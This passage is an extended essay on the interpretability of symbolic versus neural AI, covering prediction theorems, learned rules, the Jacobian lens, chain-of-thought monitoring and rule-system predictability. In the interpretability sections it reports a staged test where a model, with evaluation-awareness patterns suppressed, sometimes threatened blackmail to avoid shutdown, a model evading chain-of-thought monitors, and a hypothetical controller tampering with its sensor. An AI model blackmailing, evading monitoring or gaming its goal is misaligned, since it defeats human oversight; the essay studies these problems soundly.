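If programmers write facts about things like tyres into the code, it becomes unmanageably long, because the world is complicated. There are many types of tyre, some aren't black, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. If the system learns these facts instead, its learning algorithm might be short and easy to read. But the algorithm that produced GPT-3 was also short and easy to read, and Yudkowsky still counted GPT-3 as inscrutable.

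The dilemma refutes the hope that short source code would make an AGI readable, but it does not settle whether a different learner could have produced more readable knowledge. Byrnes considered some ways one might. One was to use fewer numbers, which would help only if the knowledge still fitted into them. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and he thought 175,000 might be few enough to understand. But an average adult knows about 20,000 words, which would leave fewer than nine numbers per word. He also did not see how replacing the matrices with an enormous causal graph of unlabeled nodes would help.

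### How complex a good predictor has to be

A theorem about prediction gives one reason to expect unreadable knowledge. Legg (2006) asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a short program could learn to predict everything that is reasonably simple.

He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101… has very low complexity. If someone tosses a coin a million times and repeats the results forever, the sequence has a complexity of about a million, because the program has to contain the tosses.

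A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns to predict a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right, though nobody needs to know when that point has come. To predict all sequences up to complexity *n*, a single predictor must learn, in this sense, every sequence whose shortest program has at most *n* bits. Legg proved that any such predictor *p* satisfies

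K(p) > n − c,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*.

The proof starts with a way to make any predictor fail. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. A program that runs this predictor and writes the opposite of each guess will produce 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor will be wrong every time, even though the pattern is easy to see. For any predictor, such a program needs only a few lines beyond the predictor's own code, so the sequence it writes is hardly more complex than the predictor.

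Suppose those extra lines take 50 bits. Then a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of a million bits or less must be longer than 999,950 bits. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time and data, and even if it can guess at random. Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact, because a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits.

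Putnam had earlier used this kind of argument against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a universal rule of inductive reasoning. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) draws the general lesson that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it learn in some circumstances and make it fail in others. The designers of a symbolic learner would also have had to choose such assumptions, but they could at least have put them in the part of the system that people wrote and could read.

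### Predictors that nobody can prove are good

Legg's second theorem is about verification, here meaning a proof, from a fixed and consistent set of axioms, that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. Legg imagined a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves this for some predictor, and prints that predictor.

The search program would be short, because it needs only the axioms, search instructions, and the number *n*, which takes only 20 bits to write when *n* is a million. If the search succeeded, the program would also be a short description of the predictor, but by the first theorem such a predictor has no description much shorter than *n* bits. When *n* is large enough, this is a contradiction, so the search must go on forever. This means that no proof from those axioms can identify a predictor this powerful,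 even though such predictors exist.

For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, Legg estimated that this happens when *n* is around 1,000. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of plain text. He concluded that people would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment, which is close to what Goertzel later recommended for AGI.

Legg's theorem limits what mathematics can prove about how powerful a learner is, but Yudkowsky wanted a proof about what an AI would be trying to do. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof that a program will never alter its goal, or that the pump controller will never open the outlet valve while the pump is off, even if little can be proved about how well the same program learns.

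### What the theorem does not show

Legg's first theorem applies only to a predictor that can learn *all* the sequences up to a given complexity. People sometimes misread it as saying that a system must be as complex as whatever it predicts, but his paper contains counterexamples. A short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict the million coin tosses perfectly, because it can read them from the data. The theorem is also about the complexity of the learner's program before any data arrive, whereas a person would be trying to read the knowledge that the learner builds up afterwards.

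The sequences that force a predictor to be long are also very slow to compute. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps, apart from a few digits at the start. The difficult sequences take longer than that. For the hundredth digit, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. Nobody has given a reason to think that facts about tyres or cellars are this slow to compute.

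The short predictor is too slow to use in practice, though. To guess the digit after the hundredth, it would run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. I think a predictor fast enough to use would probably have to be long, because it would need stored knowledge in place of that search, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

Even a long program may be readable. Complexity in Legg's sense measures the length of a thing's shortest description, not how hard it is for a person to understand. A million random ten-digit telephone numbers have a complexity of about 33 million bits, but anyone can look one up in a directory. The Collatz program fits on a few lines, but mathematicians still don't know whether it always stops. If a symbolic AGI had to contain a great deal of information, nobody could have held all of it in mind, but each piece might still have made sense.

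### Whether a simple learner turns into noise

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth guessed, based partly on Legg's theorem, that a short learning program would end up looking like noise. He gave four reasons to expect such programs to become very complicated as they approach the best possible performance, and observed that the more rigorous reasons tended to apply less widely.

His first reason is that trained transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, are complicated even though the procedures for training and running them are not very complicated. This is the only one of his four reasons that comes from built systems. It shows that a simple learner can produce a mess, but the people who designed those learners weren't trying to make them store knowledge in a readable form.

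The second is Legg's theorem, as Wyeth applied it. A trained language model can also learn from the text a user gives it, so for this purpose the predictor is the whole trained model, not the short procedure that trained it. The model's enormous size is consistent with the theorem but not explained by it, because nobody claims that a language model can learn every sequence up to some high complexity.

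Wyeth's third reason is that maximally compressed data looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. He suggested that understanding is a form of compression, so a mind with deep knowledge would look from the outside as if it were full of white noise.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to a system that compresses its knowledge as far as possible. A system that has to act quickly has good reasons not to, because compressed files are slow to search and awkward to edit. When Cyc's engineers needed speed, they made its knowledge less compact by storing answers it could have derived. A compressed file is also readable to anyone with the program that unpacks it. It would be worrying if the unpacked knowledge still weren't in human terms, but the argument about compression gives no reason to expect that.

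The last reason is Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some problems, whatever program solves the problem, there is a much faster one. According to a commenter on the post, the faster program replaces a long calculation with a table of stored answers, such as the fact that a certain other program never stops. Some of those answers may have no proof, and a person could read such an answer in the table but could never find out why it was true.

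If intelligence were like this, every improvement might add more unexplained facts. But the problems in Blum's theorem are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising objects or making plans resembles them. The same commenter added that there is a fastest program among those provably correct from the standard axioms of set theory. Designers who insisted on proof could therefore have had it for such a problem by accepting a slower program.

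Wyeth also assumed that the learner would rewrite itself. Designers could try to prevent this by letting it add to its store of knowledge but not change the code that uses the store, though this might make it less capable. Whether it could safely have rewritten its code in small, proven steps is a separate problem. The four reasons make it plausible, but do not prove, that an efficient learner's knowledge would gradually become unreadable if nothing prevented it.

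### Giving the learner a format

The best version of the reply to Byrnes is that, although nobody would type in the facts about tyres, designers would still choose the form in which the machine stored what it learned. Each concept might be a record with the same four entries: the observations that make it true, what it predicts, the data that led the machine to form it, and how often its predictions have been right. Even with a billion records, an inspector would know what to ask about any of them.

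Software could then check every record. For example, a program could search a billion uniform records for any that infer the state of the sump from the day of the week, as the engineer's Monday test did. It couldn't search knowledge spread across a neural network this way unless someone had first worked out where the network represents sumps and days.

But the format only shows how a concept works inside the system, and as the renaming test showed, that isn't enough to determine what the concept is about. Byrnes made this point with the causal graph. If it had 175 billion arrows, one might connect node 484280985 to node 687664334 with a weight of 0.034, and a reader still wouldn't know what it meant. How easy a system is to understand may depend more on its subject matter than its format. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) predicted that any model that matched GPT-4 at predicting human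 text would be hard to understand, since it would have to represent nearly everything people write about.

A format that is too restrictive also prevents the learner from expressing much of what it needs to know, but if the format can express anything, for instance because each record may contain an arbitrary program, fixing it hardly constrains what ends up in the records.

### A learned rule that a person can read

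Some learning algorithms produce readable results. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, and program synthesis searches for a whole program. As a very small example, suppose nobody has written any rules for the pump, but the caretaker has recorded four mornings and noted whether the pump should have run on each.

| Morning | Float up | Mains on | Rain overnight | Weekend | Pump should run |
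|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The learner considers rules that join conditions with "and". For each of the four observations, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. Mornings 1 and 2 differ in rain and in whether it was a weekend, so a rule that fits both must ignore those two observations. Morning 3 shows that the float has to be up, and morning 4 that the mains has to be on. The only rule left is that the pump should run if the float is up and the mains is on.

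The learner produced that rule, but it is as easy to read as one a person wrote. A reader can also catch the learner's mistakes. If the caretaker had not recorded morning 4, a learner that preferred the shortest rule would have learned that the pump should run whenever the float is up. Anyone reading that rule would see that it leaves out the electricity supply.

The example avoids two difficulties that an AGI would have faced. The first is the size of the search. With 20 observations there are about 3.5 billion possible rules of this kind, and with 100 there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A good learner can rule out huge numbers of them at once, but these rules are very simple, and richer ones are far more numerous.

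The other difficulty is that the caretaker chose the columns and gave them English names. The learned rule links the float directly to the pump and doesn't include the concept of a full sump. A learner that had to reason about pumps, drains and flood warnings might benefit from inventing that concept, and would label it something like P17. People could work out what P17 meant from the one or two rules that defined it. This would be much harder if those rules used P12 and P15, which the learner had also invented, and if those were defined by other invented concepts in turn, through hundreds of layers.

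Readable learned programs therefore exist, at least for small problems with named inputs, so learned knowledge is not always opaque. We can only conjecture whether the same methods could have produced knowledge on the scale of a general intelligence, and whether that knowledge would have stayed readable.

### Leaving the world model opaque

People may not need to read most of what a machine has learned. In the modular agent, they could read the goal and the decision procedure without reading the world model. Any machine much more intelligent than people would know things they don't understand, so some opacity is probably unavoidable. On this view, the opacity does no harm as long as the machine uses its knowledge to pursue a goal that people have read and approved. This is the most promising reply to Byrnes, because an understood algorithm and a known goal are what Yudkowsky had asked for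 all along.

The trouble is that the goal has to refer to something in the world model. If the pump controller learned its own world model, someone would have to find the part of the model that represents a dry cellar and connect the utility function to it. Suppose they choose a variable that has matched the state of the cellar on every day so far, but which really represents what the moisture sensor reports. The controller now considers sealing the sensor in a plastic bag. Its model predicts that the sensor will then certainly report "dry", so

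EU(run the pump) = 0.99, and

EU(bag the sensor) = 1.00.

The system puts a bag over the sensor. Its goal is still written as "dry cellar", and its decision procedure has worked as the designers intended. The mistake is in how the goal is connected to the learned model, and the designers would have had to understand that part of the model to find it.

The connection could be especially hard to make in a design like AIXI, whose beliefs are weights on every program that might be generating its observations. A program can predict a sensor's readings very well without any identifiable part that stands for the cellar.

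A system with a readable goal can also act strangely because its beliefs are strange. Suppose the goal does refer to the real cellar, but the world model wrongly assigns a probability of 0.999 that flooding the street will make the council install better drains, which will keep the cellar dry for good. Flooding the street then has a higher expected utility than running the pump. Someone who had read only the goal and the formula would not have expected the system to flood the street.

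Wyeth also doubted that a simple algorithm would make it any easier to determine what a system is really trying to do. A transformer's initial training has an extremely simple goal, to predict the next piece of text. But training may produce a network that pursues some aim of its own, which researchers call "inner optimization". Wyeth suspected that the simplest algorithms capable of growing into intelligence would have the same problem. In a symbolic learner, it could arise if the world model contained learned programs that did their own planning. The system would then have goals besides the one people had read.

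Designers could reduce that danger by restricting what learned programs may do, for example by allowing them to make predictions but not to choose actions. They would still have to read some of the learned model, though perhaps only the concepts used in the goal. A goal for a pump might use a single concept, but a goal such as acting in people's interests would involve health, consent, harm and many others, which people don't agree on how to define even in their own language.

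## How it would have compared with a neural network

A symbolic AGI with a partly unreadable world model might still have been the better choice if a neural network of the same ability is even harder to read, as many people assume. But *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that a much more readable way of building general intelligence probably doesn't exist.

### The case for matrices

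1a3orn starts from the claim that general intelligence probably has to be connectionist, meaning it needs a huge number of simple, similar units connected together. Every intelligent animal has a brain of this kind. Specialists spent hundreds of thousands of hours writing programs for tasks such as translation, and within a few years neural networks that an undergraduate could put together outperformed those programs. 1a3orn accepts that this evidence isn't proof.

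The fact that evolution produced brains made of neural networks is better evidence that networks are easy to find than that nothing else would work. Evolution proceeds by small changes and can't plan, so it would favour designs that can improve without anyone understanding them. Animals also evolved legs rather than wheels, even though wheels work.

The next premise is that, of the connectionist systems known to work, matrices (grids of numbers) are the easiest to study. Brain cells fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a single connection between them can take enormous effort. In an artificial network, a researcher can read every number, change one and run the network again. But this premise compares networks with brains, and people can also copy, stop and edit a symbolic program. The premise therefore counts against symbolic AGI only if intelligence has to be connectionist.

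1a3orn also argues that the difficulty comes from the subject matter rather than the matrices, and thinks this is probably true even if the other premises are false. The pump controller offers some support, because a network with a single unit can run the pump and is about as easy to read as a rule in English. It adds 1 if the float is up and 1 if the mains is on, and starts the pump if the total is above 1.5.

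Structure also affects legibility. Networks often represent more concepts in a group of units than there are units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units represent rain as (1, 0), a raised float as (0, 1) and the weekend as (0.7, 0.7). An inspector who sees (0.7, 0.7) can't tell whether the network has registered the weekend or some rain and a partly raised float. A knowledge base with three separate entries avoids this problem. When a commenter raised superposition and similar difficulties, 1a3orn conceded that the post had made networks sound too easy to interpret.

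Finally, 1a3orn compares people who call networks inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of making sense of Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, which Johannes Kepler later used to discover the laws of planetary motion. The analogy is a good reason to keep trying to understand networks, but the builders of an AI choose its design, while astronomers had to study the sky as it was. 1a3orn would presumably answer that the builders have no workable alternative, but that answer again depends on the first premise.

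### Translating a network into symbols

Critics of the post replied that its argument undermines itself. Interpretability researchers try to work out which concepts and steps a network uses. If they fully succeeded, they would have something much like a symbolic program. The critics argued that this would show a general intelligence can take a readable form, so it would have been better to write that form directly than to train a network and decode it afterwards.

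1a3orn replied that a readable version can exist even if no one could find it first. Many networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, although the tree may be extremely large. An algorithm that searched only for trees might run for billions of years without finding it.

One critic thought decision trees were too crude a test. Hand-written rules for judging chess positions worked reasonably well until networks replaced them. People who understood a subject might also need far fewer attempts than a training procedure without that understanding. 1a3orn answered that intelligence is basically the ability to cope with unfamiliar subjects, so a method that works only for subjects people already understand leaves out the main problem.

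The critics are right that a readable version might exist, but they gave no method for writing one. Even the critic who cited chess expected networks to succeed sooner wherever people tried both approaches. A compromise drew more agreement: designers would use matrices but keep the world model and the goals in separate networks. 1a3orn supported such efforts but expected limits on how far anyone could separate the parts.

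### Reading words from inside a network

Experiments can partly settle how much of a neural network people can translate into terms they understand. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it produces certain words rather than others. Researchers can now recover some of the steps that lead to a network's output.

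*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models. A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and a series of layers updates that list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The lists in the middle layers are unlabeled.

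The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, supplies provisional ones. It measures how a small change to the list at a middle layer would change the final list, for the current token and for later ones, and averages the effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle),

where *h* is the list of numbers. To read a middle layer, the researchers multiply its list by J and convert the result into token scores in the usual way. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the list would, on average across many contexts, make the model more likely to produce at some point.

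Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model output 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers used the lens to find it in the middle layers. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. An inspector could test "the sump is full" in the same way.

Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test was whether different parts of the network used the same pattern. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded at the original strength and 101 at double strength.

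These results suggest that networks contain something a little like symbols. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed that these patterns' activity was "spiky", as they would expect from a "continuous neural system that emulates discrete symbols". Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks matter. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team, reported in the same commentary that he had replicated the core claims on another developer's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expected the lens to be useful but limited.

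The patterns the lens finds account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity. The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its readings make no sense to anyone. It also lists concepts without showing how they are related. For example, a reading might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not the fact that spiders have eight legs, which a knowledge base would contain as a rule.

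Much of what a model does also bypasses these patterns. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal every sophisticated plan, because training might turn a harmful behaviour into a routine that bypasses the patterns too.

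The lens can still uncover influences that a model's output leaves out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone who read only the model's output would have thought it better behaved than it was.

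### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer. The network generates this text, called a chain of thought, the same way it generates the answer, and nothing in its design guarantees that the text reports what produced the answer. MYCIN's trace did report this, because it came from a record of the rules its engine had used.

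One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to insert a mistake into that reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the altered step. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models sometimes relied heavily on what they had written and at other times mostly ignored it. On most of the tasks they studied, larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning.

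Those models are now old, and developers have since trained models to reason at length. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put cues into multiple-choice questions and checked whether models described how a cue had influenced their answers. Three reasoning models did so much more reliably than any of the ordinary models tested. But the tasks were artificial, and mentioning a cue is only one aspect of faithfulness.

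Unfaithful reasoning can also show up as inconsistency. If a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, at least one of its arguments is wrong. If it also changes its line of argument to reach the same answer, the arguments probably didn't produce that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for this behaviour and concluded that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

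A chain of thought may be useful to a safety team even if it isn't a complete explanation, because it may reveal an intention to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a "new and fragile opportunity". According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), one reason for optimism is that a model has to use the written text as part of its computation when a task is difficult enough. The paper also says the opportunity is fragile because changes in training could make the text less informative, and new designs could move the reasoning into the network's internal numbers.

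OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company judged Astra better behaved overall and found no evidence of reasoning hidden in coded form, but it concluded that developers need ways to check a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

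Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used looped transformers, which can repeat internal processing before the model writes anything. Several safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra's own readability, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Cyc's engineers had also moved reasoning out of its most readable form to make it faster, so the developers of a symbolic AGI might have been tempted to do the same.

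### Four questions for both kinds of system

The table compares each kind of system on the same four questions. The second and fourth columns are based on evidence from systems that have been built, and the third is entirely conjecture.

| Question | Built symbolic systems (evidence) | Symbolic AGI (conjecture) | Current language models (evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a part mean? | An author's label suggests a meaning, which an inspector can test. | Hand-written symbols would keep their labels. Learned concepts might have none that people could rely on. | Researchers can attach words to some internal patterns. Swapping them often, but not always, has the predicted effect. |
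| Why did this output come? | MYCIN and Cyc could show the rules that led to an answer. | A full record might exist but be too long, or too full of invented concepts, to follow. | Written reasoning may give the real reasons. The lens recovers some unwritten steps. |
| What did the explanation leave out? | MYCIN omitted the medical reasons for its rules and much of its strategy. | Designers could require a record of the data behind each learned rule. | Written reasoning can omit important influences. The lens misses most internal activity. |
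| What can an inspector rule out? | Software can search every rule, so it can show that no rule in MYCIN recommends a particular drug. | The same search would work only if the machine used terms that people could search for. | Very little, because a method that finds no sign of a plan may have missed it. |

The comparison is partly unfair to networks, because MYCIN dealt only with infections, while a language model can discuss nearly anything people write about. A network that did only MYCIN's job might be much easier to study than Claude. A symbolic system with Claude's range might be much harder to read than MYCIN, but nobody has built one, so 1a3orn's claim about the subject matter remains untested for systems that broad.

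A symbolic design would have been most clearly better for finding forbidden content. If software searched a store of uniform records for a forbidden connection and found nothing, no record would contain it in the form the designers had specified. An empty result from the Jacobian lens is weaker evidence, because the network may represent the same connection in a pattern that the lens can't identify.

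## Whether knowing every rule lets one predict the behaviour

Searching a rule store for forbidden content won't reveal every fault, because rules that are harmless on their own can cause faults in combination. This matters for the fourth premise of the early hope, that someone who knows the rules can foresee what the system will do.

Imagine a robot that delivers medicine along a straight 60-metre hospital corridor, with its charger at one end and a ward at the other. It drives 10 metres a minute and uses 1 per cent of its battery each minute it drives. It has two rules about charging.

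1. If the robot is working on a task and the battery is below 20 per cent, break off and travel to the charger.
2. If the robot is travelling to the charger and has an urgent task, resume the task.

Rule 1 is meant to keep the battery from running flat. Rule 2 is meant to make robots that are going to the charger only because they are idle turn round for an urgent delivery. Suppose a robot is halfway to the ward with an urgent delivery when its battery falls to 19 per cent.

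| Minute | Rule that fires | Robot drives towards | Distance from charger afterwards | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 | the charger | 20 m | 18% |
| 2 | Rule 2 | the ward | 30 m | 17% |
| 3 | Rule 1 | the charger | 20 m | 16% |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 18 | Rule 2 | the ward | 30 m | 1% |
| 19 | Rule 1 | the charger | 20 m | 0% |

The robot stops 20 metres from the charger, still carrying the medicine. When the trouble began, it had enough charge to reach either end of the corridor six times over.

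The rule trace would record all this accurately. The problem arises because applying either rule makes the other's condition true. The two rules don't contradict each other, and only one applies at a time, so the engine never has a conflict to resolve. Someone who read the rules one at a time would probably approve both.

Someone who notices the problem can fix it by making rule 2 apply only when the battery is at 20 per cent or more. But to notice it, they have to consider the rules together. XCON had 6,200 rules when its maintainers found it so hard to change, which makes about 19 million pairs, and a loop can also involve three or more rules.

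### What no general method can decide

The table lets one predict the robot's behaviour by simulating it. Simulation works well for 19 minutes in a corridor, but it can't show that a system will never do something, because the system might do it just after the simulation ends. An inspector would prefer a method that can work out from any system's rules what the system will eventually do.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer even the simple question of whether a program will ever stop, which computer scientists call the halting problem. Suppose a checker always answered this question correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong either way. Legg later applied the same argument to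 predictors.

Rice's theorem extends this result from whether a program stops to what it computes. A programmer can take any program that has nothing to do with the hospital's medicine cabinet and add a final instruction to unlock the cabinet. The new program unlocks the cabinet if and only if the original stops. A general test for programs that unlock cabinets would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test can exist.

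Strictly speaking, these theorems are about programs with unlimited memory. A real robot has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. But 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A few readable if–then rules might seem too simple for such theorems to matter. Devienne, Lebegue and colleagues (1994), in *One Binary Horn Clause is Enough*, proved that a single rule is enough. A Horn clause is the type of rule used in logic programming, with one conclusion and any number of conditions joined by "and". A binary one has only one condition. A complete program also needs a fact to start from and a goal. For example, this program joins lists:

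- **Fact:** joining the empty list to any list L gives L.
- **Rule:** if joining L to M gives N, then joining "X followed by L" to M gives "X followed by N".
- **Goal:** find two lists that join to give [a, b].

It finds three answers: the empty list and [a, b], then [a] and [b], then [a, b] and the empty list. Devienne and his colleagues showed that programs of this shape, with one fact, one binary rule and one goal, can compute anything a computer can.

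The proof by Devienne and colleagues builds on work by the mathematician John Conway, who studied functions a little like the Collatz program. Each one multiplies a whole number by a fraction, which depends only on the number's remainder after division by some fixed number. Conway showed that for any program there is a function of this kind that imitates it. If the program stops when given *n*, then applying the function repeatedly, starting from 2ⁿ, gives 2 to the power of the program's output as the next power of 2. If the program runs forever, no other power of 2 ever appears. Devienne and colleagues wrote these repeated steps as a single rule about lists and combined it with an interpreter that can run any other logic program.

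The rule and the fact can stay the same for every computation, with only the goal changing. Someone who knows both still has no general method for telling whether the program will ever stop on a new goal, so knowing every rule is not enough to predict the program's behaviour in general.

The theorem doesn't show that typical rules are like this. The universal rule is so unwieldy that when the researchers used their construction to run the list-joining program, a computer with 12 megabytes of memory could run only the first four steps. The ordinary rule for joining lists has the same form but is easy to predict. So the number and form of a system's rules are poor guides to how predictable it is. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* similarly warned that even very simple systems can behave unpredictably, so a transparent structure might not lead to transparent behaviour.

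### Checking database rules before they run

Programmers faced a practical version of the robot's problem when they added rules to databases. Such a rule carries out an action when the data change, such as ordering more stock when it runs low. *An overview of production rules in database systems* (Hanson and Widom, 1993) lists other uses, including enforcing constraints and controlling access. One rule's action can trigger another rule, which may trigger the first again.

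Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein worked on this problem in the 1990s for Starburst, an experimental IBM database. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes their warning that the behaviour of rules could become a "nightmare" for the programmer. They developed tests that a computer can apply to a set of rules before the rules run.

The first test checks whether the rules are certain to stop. It uses a graph with a point for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another if the first one's action can trigger the second. If the arrows form no loop, every chain of rules must end. In the robot's graph, rules 1 and 2 point to each other, so the test would have flagged the pair before the robot left the charger.

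Another test checks whether the result depends on the order in which the rules fire. Suppose a shop's database has one rule that adds £5 for postage to each new order and another that takes 10 per cent off any order over £50. For an order of £60, adding postage first gives £65 and then £58.50. Applying the discount first gives £54 and then £59. If the rules are certain to stop firing, and no two rules that could fire in either order interfere in this way, the database will end up in the same state whatever the order. If two rules interfere, the programmer can decide which goes first.

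These tests offer guarantees, but they are conservative. The original graph ignored the rules' conditions, so it would still contain a loop after someone fixed rule 2. Later researchers improved on this by working out how one rule's action affects another's condition. Debray and Hickey, in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules*, pointed out that useful rules often form loops because they are meant to repeat until the data meet some condition. Their method could show that many such loops end.

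Whether an arbitrary set of database rules will stop is also undecidable, so no improved test can settle every case. *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* explains that a partial test is still useful, because programmers need to examine only the rules it couldn't clear. Researchers also designed a language of meta-rules that lets a computer quickly determine whether a rule will never fire or whether two rules can ever fire together. AT&T found a system based on this language useful in a billing application.

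This evidence comes from built systems, so it shows that people can predict some important things about large sets of rules without simulating them. These predictions are rather limited, though. The tests can guarantee that the shop's rules will stop and always charge the same price, but not that the price is right.

### Wiener and Samuel

Long before anyone built these tools, two scientists argued in the journal *Science* about whether people can foresee what their own programs will do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, started the argument with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

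His main example was a program that learns to play draughts (checkers). It scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they can move. From time to time it stops playing and uses the record of past games to work out which weights would have best fitted the winning ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. That person might not have foreseen its tactics or its weights.

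Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they would do so too slowly. He argued that understanding has to keep pace with the machine to prevent a disaster. A driver who sees a wall too late can understand the situation perfectly and still hit it. The owner of an automatic bottle factory running at maximum output may go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

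Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known draughts program of this kind, replied in September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he writes, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

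Samuel didn't change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's later concern about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified.

Samuel was right that a program needs no will of its own to surprise people, but his argument is about where a machine's behaviour comes from. Wiener's was about whether people can work out that behaviour in time. The delivery robot does nothing that its programmers didn't put in, yet neither of the two expected a flat battery. Everything that follows from a set of axioms is likewise already in them, but mathematicians can spend centuries looking for it. Samuel's own program could beat him at draughts, which suggests that he couldn't foresee everything that followed from what he had put into it.

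Samuel's 1981 verdict is fair evidence that the computers of the previous twenty years had not caused the disasters Wiener feared. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted what those computers would do, since a program can surprise people without harming them.

### Why a good planner's moves are hard to foresee

The robot is hard to predict because its rules don't add up to a sensible plan, but a machine can also be hard to predict because it plans well. Yudkowsky named the second problem after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who never wrote the story he considered important, about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. When Vinge once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

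Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states that in games too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent player can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*, so almost nobody could have predicted its every move unaided.

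A reader of the entry objected that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. That's true, and it shows that the principle is about how much calculation a prediction takes, not about whether the rules are known. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who took one minute over each would need about 380 years to reproduce a single second of its search. Knowing its program perfectly would still not help them guess its next move during a game, which was Wiener's point about speed.

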